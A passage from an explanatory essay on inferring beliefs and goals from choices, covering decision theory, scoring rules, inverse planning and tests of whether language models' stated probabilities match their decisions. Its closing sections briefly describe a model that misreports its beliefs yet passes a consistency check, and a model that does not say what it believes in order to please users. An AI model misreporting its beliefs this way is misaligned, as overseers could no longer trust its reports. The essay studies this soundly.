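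This would recover the downhearted husband's opinion. It wouldn't fully recover the devastated husband's, but it would at least show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because of grief and not because he is sure she will live. But nobody can actually offer him these lotteries. He has to say what he would prefer if her chances were different from what he thinks they are, and the theorist has to trust his answer. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. But if Mrs Smith is willing to trust what her husband says about imaginary lotteries, she might as well ask him directly what he thinks her chances are.

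An observer who only wants to predict what someone will do does not need to separate probabilities from utilities, because the products *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) are enough. A bookmaker taking Mr Smith's bets can therefore ignore whether he is pessimistic or downhearted, although his wife needs to know.

### Are the numbers beliefs?

Suppose that utilities don't depend on the state. Savage showed that someone who meets his conditions chooses *as if* she had certain degrees of belief, which may not be enough to show that she has them. In 2000 Lyle Zynda pointed out that the same choices also fit a quite different account. Replace each *p*(*s*) by

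*b*(*s*) = 9*p*(*s*) + 1,

which runs from 1 to 10. A woman who thinks rain 30 per cent likely then has a *b* of 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for dry weather, which no longer add up as probabilities should. But suppose she also doesn't maximise expected utility, and instead ranks actions by the sum of (*b*(*s*) − 1) *u*(*a*, *s*). Leaving the umbrella then scores 2.7 × (−5) = −13.5, and taking it scores −9. These are nine times the original figures, so she makes all the same choices.

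Arguably, *b* is only *p* on another scale, and Davidson's comparison with temperatures seems fair here. Both scales rank events in the same order of likelihood, so Zynda's example is a much smaller problem for an observer than state-dependent utility is. It is more damaging to anyone who wants to prove from choices alone that rational people's beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against reducing degrees of belief to preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes, so no bet could reveal his opinions. If degrees of belief were just a feature of preferences, he could not have any, yet he may well think rain is more likely than snow.

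Lewis's point about the faulty calculator suggests that the monk's states count as opinions because of what such states do in most people. This is a better answer than saying that they *would* guide his choices if he wanted something, because whatever gave him desires might change his opinions too, and then his new choices would not show what he thinks now. On Lewis's view, belief and choice are still connected in general, but the monk's own choices are no evidence of what he believes. The devastated Mr Smith is in much the same position, though only about bets on his wife's death.

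Most people are not like the monk, but they don't meet Savage's conditions either. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. If their choices simply followed their degrees of belief, they would have to think that red and black were each less than 50 per cent likely in the second urn, though one of the two must come up.

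Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that theorems like Savage's cannot explain what degrees of belief are or justify the rules of rationality. Savage's theorem seems to fail as an account of what belief is, since people who prefer to bet on Ellsberg's urn with known proportions violate its axioms but still have beliefs. An observer can still use the theorem as an approximation, or try to model the irrational ways people actually choose.

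### Paying for honest answers

A researcher can ask people for their degrees of belief, rather than infer them from ordinary choices, and pay them so that they expect to earn the most by answering honestly. Psychologists and economists call any such procedure elicitation. A poorly chosen payment rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r* of rain and receives *r* pounds if it rains and 1 − *r* pounds if it doesn't. If she thinks rain is 60 per cent likely, she expects 52 pence for saying so, but 60 pence for claiming to be certain of rain.

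A quadratic scoring rule removes the temptation to exaggerate. She starts with a pound and loses (1 − *r*)² if it rains and *r*² if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is *p*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her choice of *r* doesn't affect the last term. The term (*r* − *p*)² is never negative and is zero only if *r* = *p*, so she loses least by reporting exactly what she believes.

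The argument assumes that she wants to maximise her expected payment. A risk-averse forecaster may prefer to say 50 per cent, because she then receives 75 pence whatever the weather. In 2013 Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published a version that avoids this problem, the binarized scoring rule, in which the score is the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who wants the best chance of the prize should answer honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

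The binarized rule does not help with state-dependent utility. If the prize is worth *w* to her when it rains and *z* when it doesn't, her best report is *pw*/(*pw* + (1 − *p*)*z*), which equals *p* only if *w* = *z* or she is certain. The downhearted Mr Smith would put his wife's chance of dying at one third under this rule, as he did when betting.

### What people do when researchers pay them

To see whether the binarized rule works on people, a researcher needs to know what they believe already. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, arranged this by telling students the answer. A computer would select a red urn or a blue one, and the students knew the chance of red, for example 8 in 10. They then had to report how likely red was, for a chance of winning $8. With an 80 per cent chance of red, their options included these:

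| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Every student was told that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning. Some also saw the chances of winning for each report, though not the overall chance. These students reported a different figure from the one they had been told 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for students who did not see these details. When the true chance was not 50 per cent, the gap widened to 52.8 against 20.3 per cent. Only 15 per cent of those who saw the details always reported the correct figure, compared with half of the others.

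The details of the payment, which are supposed to make people honest, had made the students less so. Many of the wrong answers moved towards 50 per cent. One student explained that staying there gave a 75 per cent chance of the $8 whichever urn it was. That lowered the student's chance of winning by nine percentage points whenever the true chance of an urn was 80 per cent, but by the formula above, a report that is off by ten points lowers the chance of winning by only one point. The students' attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport.

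Danz and colleagues then gave people a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. It reduced wrong answers when the true chance was not 50 per cent, but only to 39.8 per cent. Another group began without the details and saw their chances of winning only after each round. Their wrong answers rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Some confusion clearly remains without the details, since a fifth of those answers were wrong, but the rest of the pattern is hard to explain except by the payments.

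Such errors can change a study's conclusion. Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men choose to compete in tournaments more often than women do, partly because men are more overconfident. When Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment and elicited beliefs without showing people the details, they found the same thing. When they showed people the details, men still competed more, but the difference in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

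Researchers still have reason to pay people for their answers. According to earlier studies cited in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), payments designed to reward honesty get better answers than other payments, and those get better answers than none. But Danz and colleagues conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The binarized rule seems to work best when people accept the researcher's assurance that honesty pays and don't look into how.

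### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

Even an honest report may not be the belief that guides what someone does. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play fourteen games in which each of two players picks one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. The players also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to pick each action. Given those probabilities, a player only has to work out which of her own actions would pay most on average and choose it.

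Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that, on average, players failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. This is better than chance, since someone choosing at random among three actions would fail about two thirds of the time, but it is a poor result for anyone hoping to infer beliefs from play. A statistical test that allowed for random error still rejected the hypothesis that the players' actions and stated beliefs were consistent, so occasional slips alone do not explain the failures.

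The players seemed to think harder about their opponents when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. Suppose a player says that her opponent will probably choose left, because left pays him best, but then picks the action that would do best if he chose at random. An observer who saw only her action would conclude that she had no idea what he would do, while one who heard only her stated belief would expect her to play differently.

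Perhaps asking people what they believe makes them form a belief they didn't have before. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found that asking for beliefs could change how people played a repeated game, though only in the early rounds and only for players whose possible winnings were very unequal. In the fourteen games, however, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that stating beliefs mostly had no significant effect on the actions people chose afterwards. If being asked did give players a new belief about their opponents, most of them apparently didn't use it when they played.

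## Inverting a model of planning to infer beliefs and goals

The players who ignored their own stated beliefs would mislead any observer who assumed that people always choose the best action by their own lights. An observer can allow for mistakes if he first specifies how likely they are. To do this he needs a planner, a rule that gives the probability of each action for an agent with belief *b* and goal *g*. He then uses Bayes's theorem to work backwards from an action *a* that he has seen:

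P(*b*, *g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*, *g*) P(*b*, *g*).

The last term, the prior, is how likely he thought this belief and goal were before the agent acted.

Researchers mostly use a planner that picks better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(*β*EU), where EU is the action's expected utility to the agent and *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. In the earlier example, the woman's expected utility was −1 for taking the umbrella and −1.5 for leaving it. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random. If it is 1, she takes the umbrella 62 per cent of the time, and if it is 10, she takes it 99 per cent of the time.

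Suppose the observer considers only four explanations of why she took the umbrella. The first prior below assigns them equal probability. The second is for an observer who has heard that a friend wants the umbrella back.

| Belief | Goal | Chance of taking it | First prior | Result | Second prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is likely | Stay dry | 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 36.4% |
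| Rain is unlikely | Return the umbrella | 0.4 | 25% | 25% | 60% | 54.5% |
| Rain is unlikely | Stay dry | 0.2 | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Rain is likely | Keep her hands free | 0.2 | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 4.5% |

With equal priors, he divides each chance by their total, 1.6. He then adds the rows that share a belief to find how likely she is to hold it. The first observer is now 62.5 per cent confident that she thinks rain likely, and the second about 41 per cent. Seeing her take the umbrella made both observers more confident of this, but only the first considers it more likely than not.

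Bayes's theorem would not help a historian choose between the three explanations of Louis XIV's decision if all three made an attack on the Rhine equally likely. Their relative probabilities would stay the same, so applying it would only make her state how plausible she had found each one to begin with. The theorem also cannot distinguish between two women whose different degrees of belief are offset by state-dependent utilities.

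### The food trucks

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people understand one another roughly by inverting a model of planning. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the idea to beliefs and desires together. The best-known test is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017).

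In a typical scenario, a hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, though no Mexican truck appears.

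The model gives the same result. Its student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes's theorem and then walks towards food using the noisy planner described above. Each step carries a small penalty, so he would not walk round the building without a reason. The model starts with many combinations of initial beliefs and tastes, all roughly equally likely, and weights each by how well it predicts his path.

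Sixteen people watched animations of such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues correlated these ratings with the predictions of their model and of three simpler ones, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desire | Correlation with ratings of belief |
|---|---|---|
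| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model predicted people's judgements of desires well but did less well on beliefs, where it was hardly better than the movement cues. These cues amount to rules of thumb, such as that someone walking towards a spot thinks there is a truck there. This result weakens the case that people must be inverting a model of planning when they judge beliefs. Baker and colleagues answer that the rules of thumb needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and that the resulting predictions fell into two clumps with little variation within either. In their second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out which food cart was where. The full model's predictions correlated with these answers at 0.91,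 against 0.61 for the movement cues.

All these figures measure agreement with human observers, who might be wrong. The "student" was a triangle that the researchers moved around a screen, so it had no beliefs against which to check the observers' answers. The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as the triangle did in them, so the results do not show how people interpret irrational behaviour. Baker and colleagues think people probably do plan well when walking to lunch, so observers who assume this may be right about them. They add that observers may make the same assumption in situations where people plan badly.

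### Temptation and the closed noodle shop

Many human failings are systematic, so random slips are a poor model of them. Someone who smokes every day but wishes she could stop makes the same mistake each time. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random will find her lapses too frequent to be mistakes and conclude that she wants to smoke.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of planning for agents whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. The agent divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and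 takes the $100.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. The model can explain her route by supposing that she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but knows herself better, so she avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the café.

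If Beth's route passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles, believed the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it wasn't. The model therefore has to infer her tastes, beliefs and impatience together. If it assigns a high probability to her having thought the shop was open, it must also assign a high probability to her liking noodles, because otherwise she would have had no reason to go that way. If she knew the shop was closed, we can't tell from her route whether she likes noodles.

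Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. A group of 120 people who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and who had seen her choose the café before, rated temptation the best explanation. People without this information more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. In a last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought she did, with a margin of error of seven points. This is too close to an even split to show that most people infer a preference for the café, though it does suggest that they don't simply count choices. The model was again judged against human opinion, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

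### Letting a language model build the model

A researcher has to build each of these models by hand, deciding in advance which beliefs and goals the agent might have. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a language model. Given a story and a question, the language model proposes which mental states matter and a few possibilities for each, then estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes's theorem. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or uses more of the story, and calculates again.

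In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a colleague swaps it for almond milk, and she then makes a cappuccino with it. Under AutoToM's first model, Noor was equally likely to believe that the pitcher held oat milk or almond milk. After AutoToM enlarged the model, the probability of oat milk, the correct answer, rose to 90 per cent. Across five sets of such questions, AutoToM averaged 82 per cent correct, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o, the language model it was using, and 74 per cent for the best reasoning model tested. On the food-truck task, its inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.88 for desire and 0.73 for belief.

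These questions have correct answers because whoever wrote the stories decided what the characters believed. AutoToM also stops enlarging its model once its confidence in an answer is high enough relative to the computation needed to continue, so it can stop with high confidence in a wrong answer.

AutoToM is too slow to help someone in real time. In 2026 an overlapping group, Zhang, Lu and colleagues, published a faster successor in *MindZero*. They trained small language models to guess people's goals from their actions, rewarding guesses that made the actions likely. The training needed no data on people's actual goals. In simulated household tasks, one of these models helped a simulated person finish 19.1 per cent faster, compared with 17.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, neither of which had time to reason at length. With twelve human participants, the improvement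 was 19.7 per cent with the small model and 23.4 per cent with Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance. A large general model can therefore do about as well at this task without special training. In a simpler grid world, however, neither large model helped at all, because their guesses kept changing.

Other papers address parts of the problem that these systems handle poorly. *Who Knows What* (2026) compares AutoToM with a method that focuses on what each person was in a position to know. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a system that takes movements rather than text as input and assigns explicit probabilities to beliefs and desires, so that researchers can alter one and see what changes. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) considers agents who make inferences about other agents. For example, Zoe might run into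 Ali at a bar, infer that he works nearby, and choose tomorrow's bar accordingly. To predict her choice, we have to model her inference about him as part of our own inference about her.

The training of MindZero also showed a general weakness of the method, which is that actions alone do not rule out implausible goals. A model could earn a high reward by guessing that the person wanted to move every object in the house, because anything she picked up would fit that goal. To prevent this, the researchers had another language model mark down implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

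### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this weakness is very general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, computer scientists' term for inferring an agent's reward function from her behaviour. A reward function *R* represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each state of the world. A policy *π* specifies what she does in every state. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, *p*(*R*). They assumed, in the observer's favour, that he already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. He then looks for a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

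*Theorem.* For every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

*Proof.* Let *p* be the planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = *π*.

So the woman's habit of taking an umbrella on grey mornings fits a desire to stay dry, a desire to get soaked or a passion for stamps. The obvious reply is that a planner that ignores her desires is absurd, and that a simplicity requirement would exclude it. Scientists usually deal with far-fetched hypotheses in this way. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

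1. (*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0). She cares about nothing, so every action has a reward of 0, and her planner produces *π* regardless.
2. (*p*<sub>*g*</sub>, *R*<sub>*π*</sub>). Whatever she does in each state has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. Her planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. (−*p*<sub>*g*</sub>, −*R*<sub>*π*</sub>). Whatever she does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0. Her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

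All three accounts produce exactly her policy. On the second, she wants to take the umbrella on grey mornings and leave it on blue ones, for no further reason. On the third, she always does what she hates.

To measure simplicity, let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of *x*. Take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits her policy. A program that produces this pair needs only a short extra instruction, to apply *p* to *R*, in order to produce *π*:

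*K*(*π*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁.

A program that produces *π* also needs only a short addition to produce the first absurd pair:

*K*(*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*π*) + *c*₂.

Putting these together,

*K*(*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁ + *c*₂.

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the absurd pair is at most *c*₁ + *c*₂ longer than the simplest. The same reasoning works for the other two. The size of the constants depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is just the symbol "0", but in any ordinary language both constants are small.

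Simplicity cannot even distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. The planner −*p* treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is *π*. A woman who wants to stay dry and plans well therefore behaves the same way as one who wants to get wet but plans for the opposite of what she wants, and a program for the second is only two minus signs longer.

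Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a conjecture. The part they have proved is already a problem for anyone who hoped that simplicity would pick out the true account.

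### How the problem spreads to beliefs

The theorem is about rewards, not beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the planner's shortcomings, along with forgetfulness and failure to think ahead. So if an observer cannot tell which planner a person has, he cannot infer her beliefs from it either.

We can write the planner as *p*(*b*, *R*), with her beliefs *b* as a separate input. The proof still works, since we can choose a planner that produces *π* whatever *b* and *R* are, so any belief fits her behaviour. The perverse planner also has a counterpart here. A woman who thinks rain is 30 per cent likely and plans normally will act the same as one who thinks it is 70 per cent likely but always plans as if the probability of no rain were the probability of rain.

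The second woman is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which both explanations are plausible. Alice holds a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. That is unlikely, though Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, having concluded from his manner that he has the tens. Alice plans sensibly in both cases, but her goals and her beliefs about who will win are opposite.

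Despite the theorem, we can infer beliefs once the goal and the planner are settled. If we know that Alice wants the money and plays sensibly, her call shows that she thought her chances good enough. The theorem also doesn't show that her beliefs are indeterminate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if Alice were a computer program, we might find out which Alice she was by reading the code. One version would calculate her chances from the cards and call if they were above a half, and the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they were below a half. We would still have to be sure that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" actually represented that chance.

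### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and people cannot have learned them from behaviour alone. Davidson's interpreter relies on the principle of charity for the same purpose.

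Assuming that people are roughly rational excludes the woman who cares about nothing and the one who hates everything she does, but not the woman who wants to do whatever she does, because she is perfectly rational. To exclude her, we also have to assume something about desires, for example that people mostly want outcomes, such as being dry, and want the same ones on different mornings. MindZero's training did this by giving a lower score to the apple in the dishwasher.

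Everyone accepts these assumptions, but they are worth stating because the cases people argue about are seldom so clear. One observer thinks the smoker wants to smoke, and another thinks she wants to stop and keeps failing. Both accounts treat her as a recognisable human being, and observers may favour one because of their upbringing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

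Mathematicians have found out how much follows once the observer does assume a planner. Suppose that the woman has the noisy planner described earlier, with *β* equal to 1, and that she takes her umbrella on 62 per cent of similar mornings. Then

log(0.62 / 0.38) = EU(umbrella) − EU(no umbrella),

so taking it is better for her by about 0.5. Her occasional lapses are useful here, because their frequency shows how much she prefers one option to the other. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that if an agent of this kind pursues the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover those rewards up to a constant. Their result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, which allows any planner at all.

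The equation gives only expected utilities, which again do not determine the student's beliefs on their own. To infer his beliefs, Baker and colleagues assumed that his tastes stay the same throughout his walk. When he turns the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back, only his beliefs can have changed, so his turning back is evidence of what he had hoped to find. The assumption is reasonable for a short walk to lunch, but much less so for Mr Smith, because the news that his wife had died would change both his beliefs and the value he placed on money.

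The observer's task is easier if he knows the agent's goal from another source, for example because he set the task himself. He can watch how she pursues goals he knows about, learn what mistakes she tends to make, and allow for them when he does not know the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann think a method like this is promising, but it requires assuming that she plans in the same way in both cases. The observer may also know her goal and still be unable to tell what she believes. A chess program's designers know that its goal is to win. If it gives up its queen, they cannot tell from the move whether it has found a forced checkmate or overlooked its opponent's reply, unless they know how far ahead it looks.

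## Testing whether a language model's outputs reveal beliefs

A language model learns from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Unlike a chess program, it can be asked what it expects to happen, and it will readily answer and put a number on its confidence. But its answer is one more output, and an observer still has to decide whether it reflects a belief. Some philosophers think it obviously does, while others doubt that a model's words mean anything at all. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so experiments alone are unlikely to end them.

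### Whether there is anything to reveal

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the most direct argument that language models have beliefs. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, we can see that it understands the question and correctly answers Paris. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They add that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans".

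Cappelen and Dever are good at exposing bad arguments against the view that language models have understanding and beliefs. The common claim that a model is just autocomplete doesn't show that it understands nothing, just as the fact that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton doesn't show that it is worthless. Nor do a model's mistakes show that it has no beliefs, since children make things up all the time and still have beliefs.

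Their own argument is weakest at the start. A sceptic can agree that the program printed "Paris" but object that saying it "understands" already assumes it has a mind. They reply that we recognise understanding in other people without examining their brains. We do, but Block's machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous list, would also seem to understand the question, and most people would decide it didn't once they found the list. So a program's apparent understanding gives us some reason to attribute beliefs to it, but what we later learn about how it produced the answer may cancel that reason.

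In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They accept that people can still learn true things from the outputs. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects their conclusion about meaning. For an observer interested in belief, the more important difficulty is that it is about as controversial whether models have intentions as whether they have beliefs, so a claim about their intentions can hardly settle whether they have beliefs. A speaker can also have beliefs even if his words lack meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud phonetically. We may wonder whether the sentences mean anything when he says them,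 but he certainly has beliefs.

A more moderate sceptic could compare a language model to a printing press, which passes on what people have written without adding anything of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. They defend it up to a point, since even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human writing that a model learned from. But they think it has trouble explaining new names for new things. Suppose a model writes a program, calls one part of it Marmalade, and explains what Marmalade does. Nobody has used the word for that part before, so earlier usage can't explain why the word refers to it. If the model intended the word to name that part, the intention would explain the reference.

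Interpretivists can easily accept this explanation because they do not require a model to contain anything like a human mind. In a 2025 guide to what ChatGPT wants, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. This makes the dispute partly testable, though the proposal doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be.

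Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether models behave consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which are models with access to files and other software. These agents break a task into steps, write and test a program, and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and wants to remove it. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions. This may be a problem for attributing desires to the agent itself, but an observer who set the goal can infer more about the agent's beliefs from its actions.

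They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing anything. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps there is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply allows the model to have stable beliefs, but its answers would then be poor evidence of them.

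### Could a stated probability be the belief behind a decision?

A doctor might tell a patient that he has a 30 per cent chance of heart disease while treating him as if the chance were much higher. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of mismatch in language models. The researchers gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely he was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then compared both answers with whether the patient had the condition.

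If the stated probability really is the belief behind the decision, it should meet two requirements. First, it should contain everything the model knows that bears on both the patient's condition and the decision. Take 100 patients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, 30 of whom have it. Suppose it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and is right about 20, while only 10 of the other 60 are ill. Its decisions then separate the sick from the healthy better than its stated probability does, so it must have used information that it left out of its report. Let *p* be the stated probability and *a* the decision. The requirement is that

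P(ill | *p*, *a*) = P(ill | *p*).

The researchers can check this without knowing how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. For an agent with degree of belief *p*, the expected utility of *a* is

*p* *u*(*a*, ill) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*a*, well).

The patient's details affect this sum only through *p*. Whatever the utilities are, the agent has the same reasons for and against each decision for any two patients with the same *p*. If it treats them differently, the difference must be due to chance, and so would be unrelated to which patients are sick.

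This argument assumes that utility depends on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, but not on his other details. Without that assumption, we could say that the model likes diagnosing heart disease in seventy-year-old smokers, and we could explain any behaviour in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's woman who wants to do whatever she does raised the same difficulty, and the researchers exclude her by assumption too.

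An agent that stated probabilities at random and decided at random would meet the first requirement, since its decisions would tell us nothing about anyone. The second requirement is therefore that the agent's choices shift with the stated probability. If there are only two options, the chance of a diagnosis must rise as *p* rises. With three, let *d*ₐ be how much better decision *a* is when the patient is ill than when he is well, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model makes that decision when it states *p*. Then

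Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ

must not fall as *p* rises, and must increase whenever the pattern of choices changes. The researchers don't know the values of *d*ₐ, so they search for any values that would make this true. A model fails only if there are none.

Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model meets both requirements, its answers could have come from a roughly rational agent who believed exactly what it reported. They point out that this does not show that the model is such an agent, since one that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass. Suppose a model believed every risk was half the figure it stated, and acted on the lower figure. Its decisions would still depend only on the stated figure and shift with it, so the model would pass, and an observer would attribute its apparent caution to its utilities. An observer of Mr Smith, the surgeon betting on his wife's operation, could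 make the same mistake.

The researchers tested four models on four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used real patient records, one for heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used simulated children with a fever or persistent crying, based on probabilities supplied by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, and each model answered every case five times. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted who was ill from the model's stated probability alone, and then from that probability and the model's decision together.

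| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the decision | Tasks, out of four, in which choices clearly shifted with the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The average reduction could be due to chance for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The failures were worst for heart disease, where the decision reduced the error by 16.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.1 per cent for fever. Only Llama, on the fever task, clearly violated the second requirement. Correcting the stated probabilities for systematic over- or underconfidence did not remove the failures, as we should expect, because rescaling a report cannot add information missing from it.

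Some of the failure may come from asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. The researchers did this so that one answer would not influence the other, but a model's estimate can vary between conversations. If it gives a probability of 30 per cent in one and decides on the basis of 40 per cent in the other, the decision adds information, as a second doctor's opinion would, even though neither answer is deceptive.

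### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for such variation by treating the stated probability as one imperfect sign of belief among several. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas:

1. The model reads a patient's details and considers whether he has chronic kidney disease.
2. It reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the werewolves' team, and considers whether a certain player is a werewolf.
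3. It reads the materials of an experiment in social science and considers which of two groups had the higher average result.

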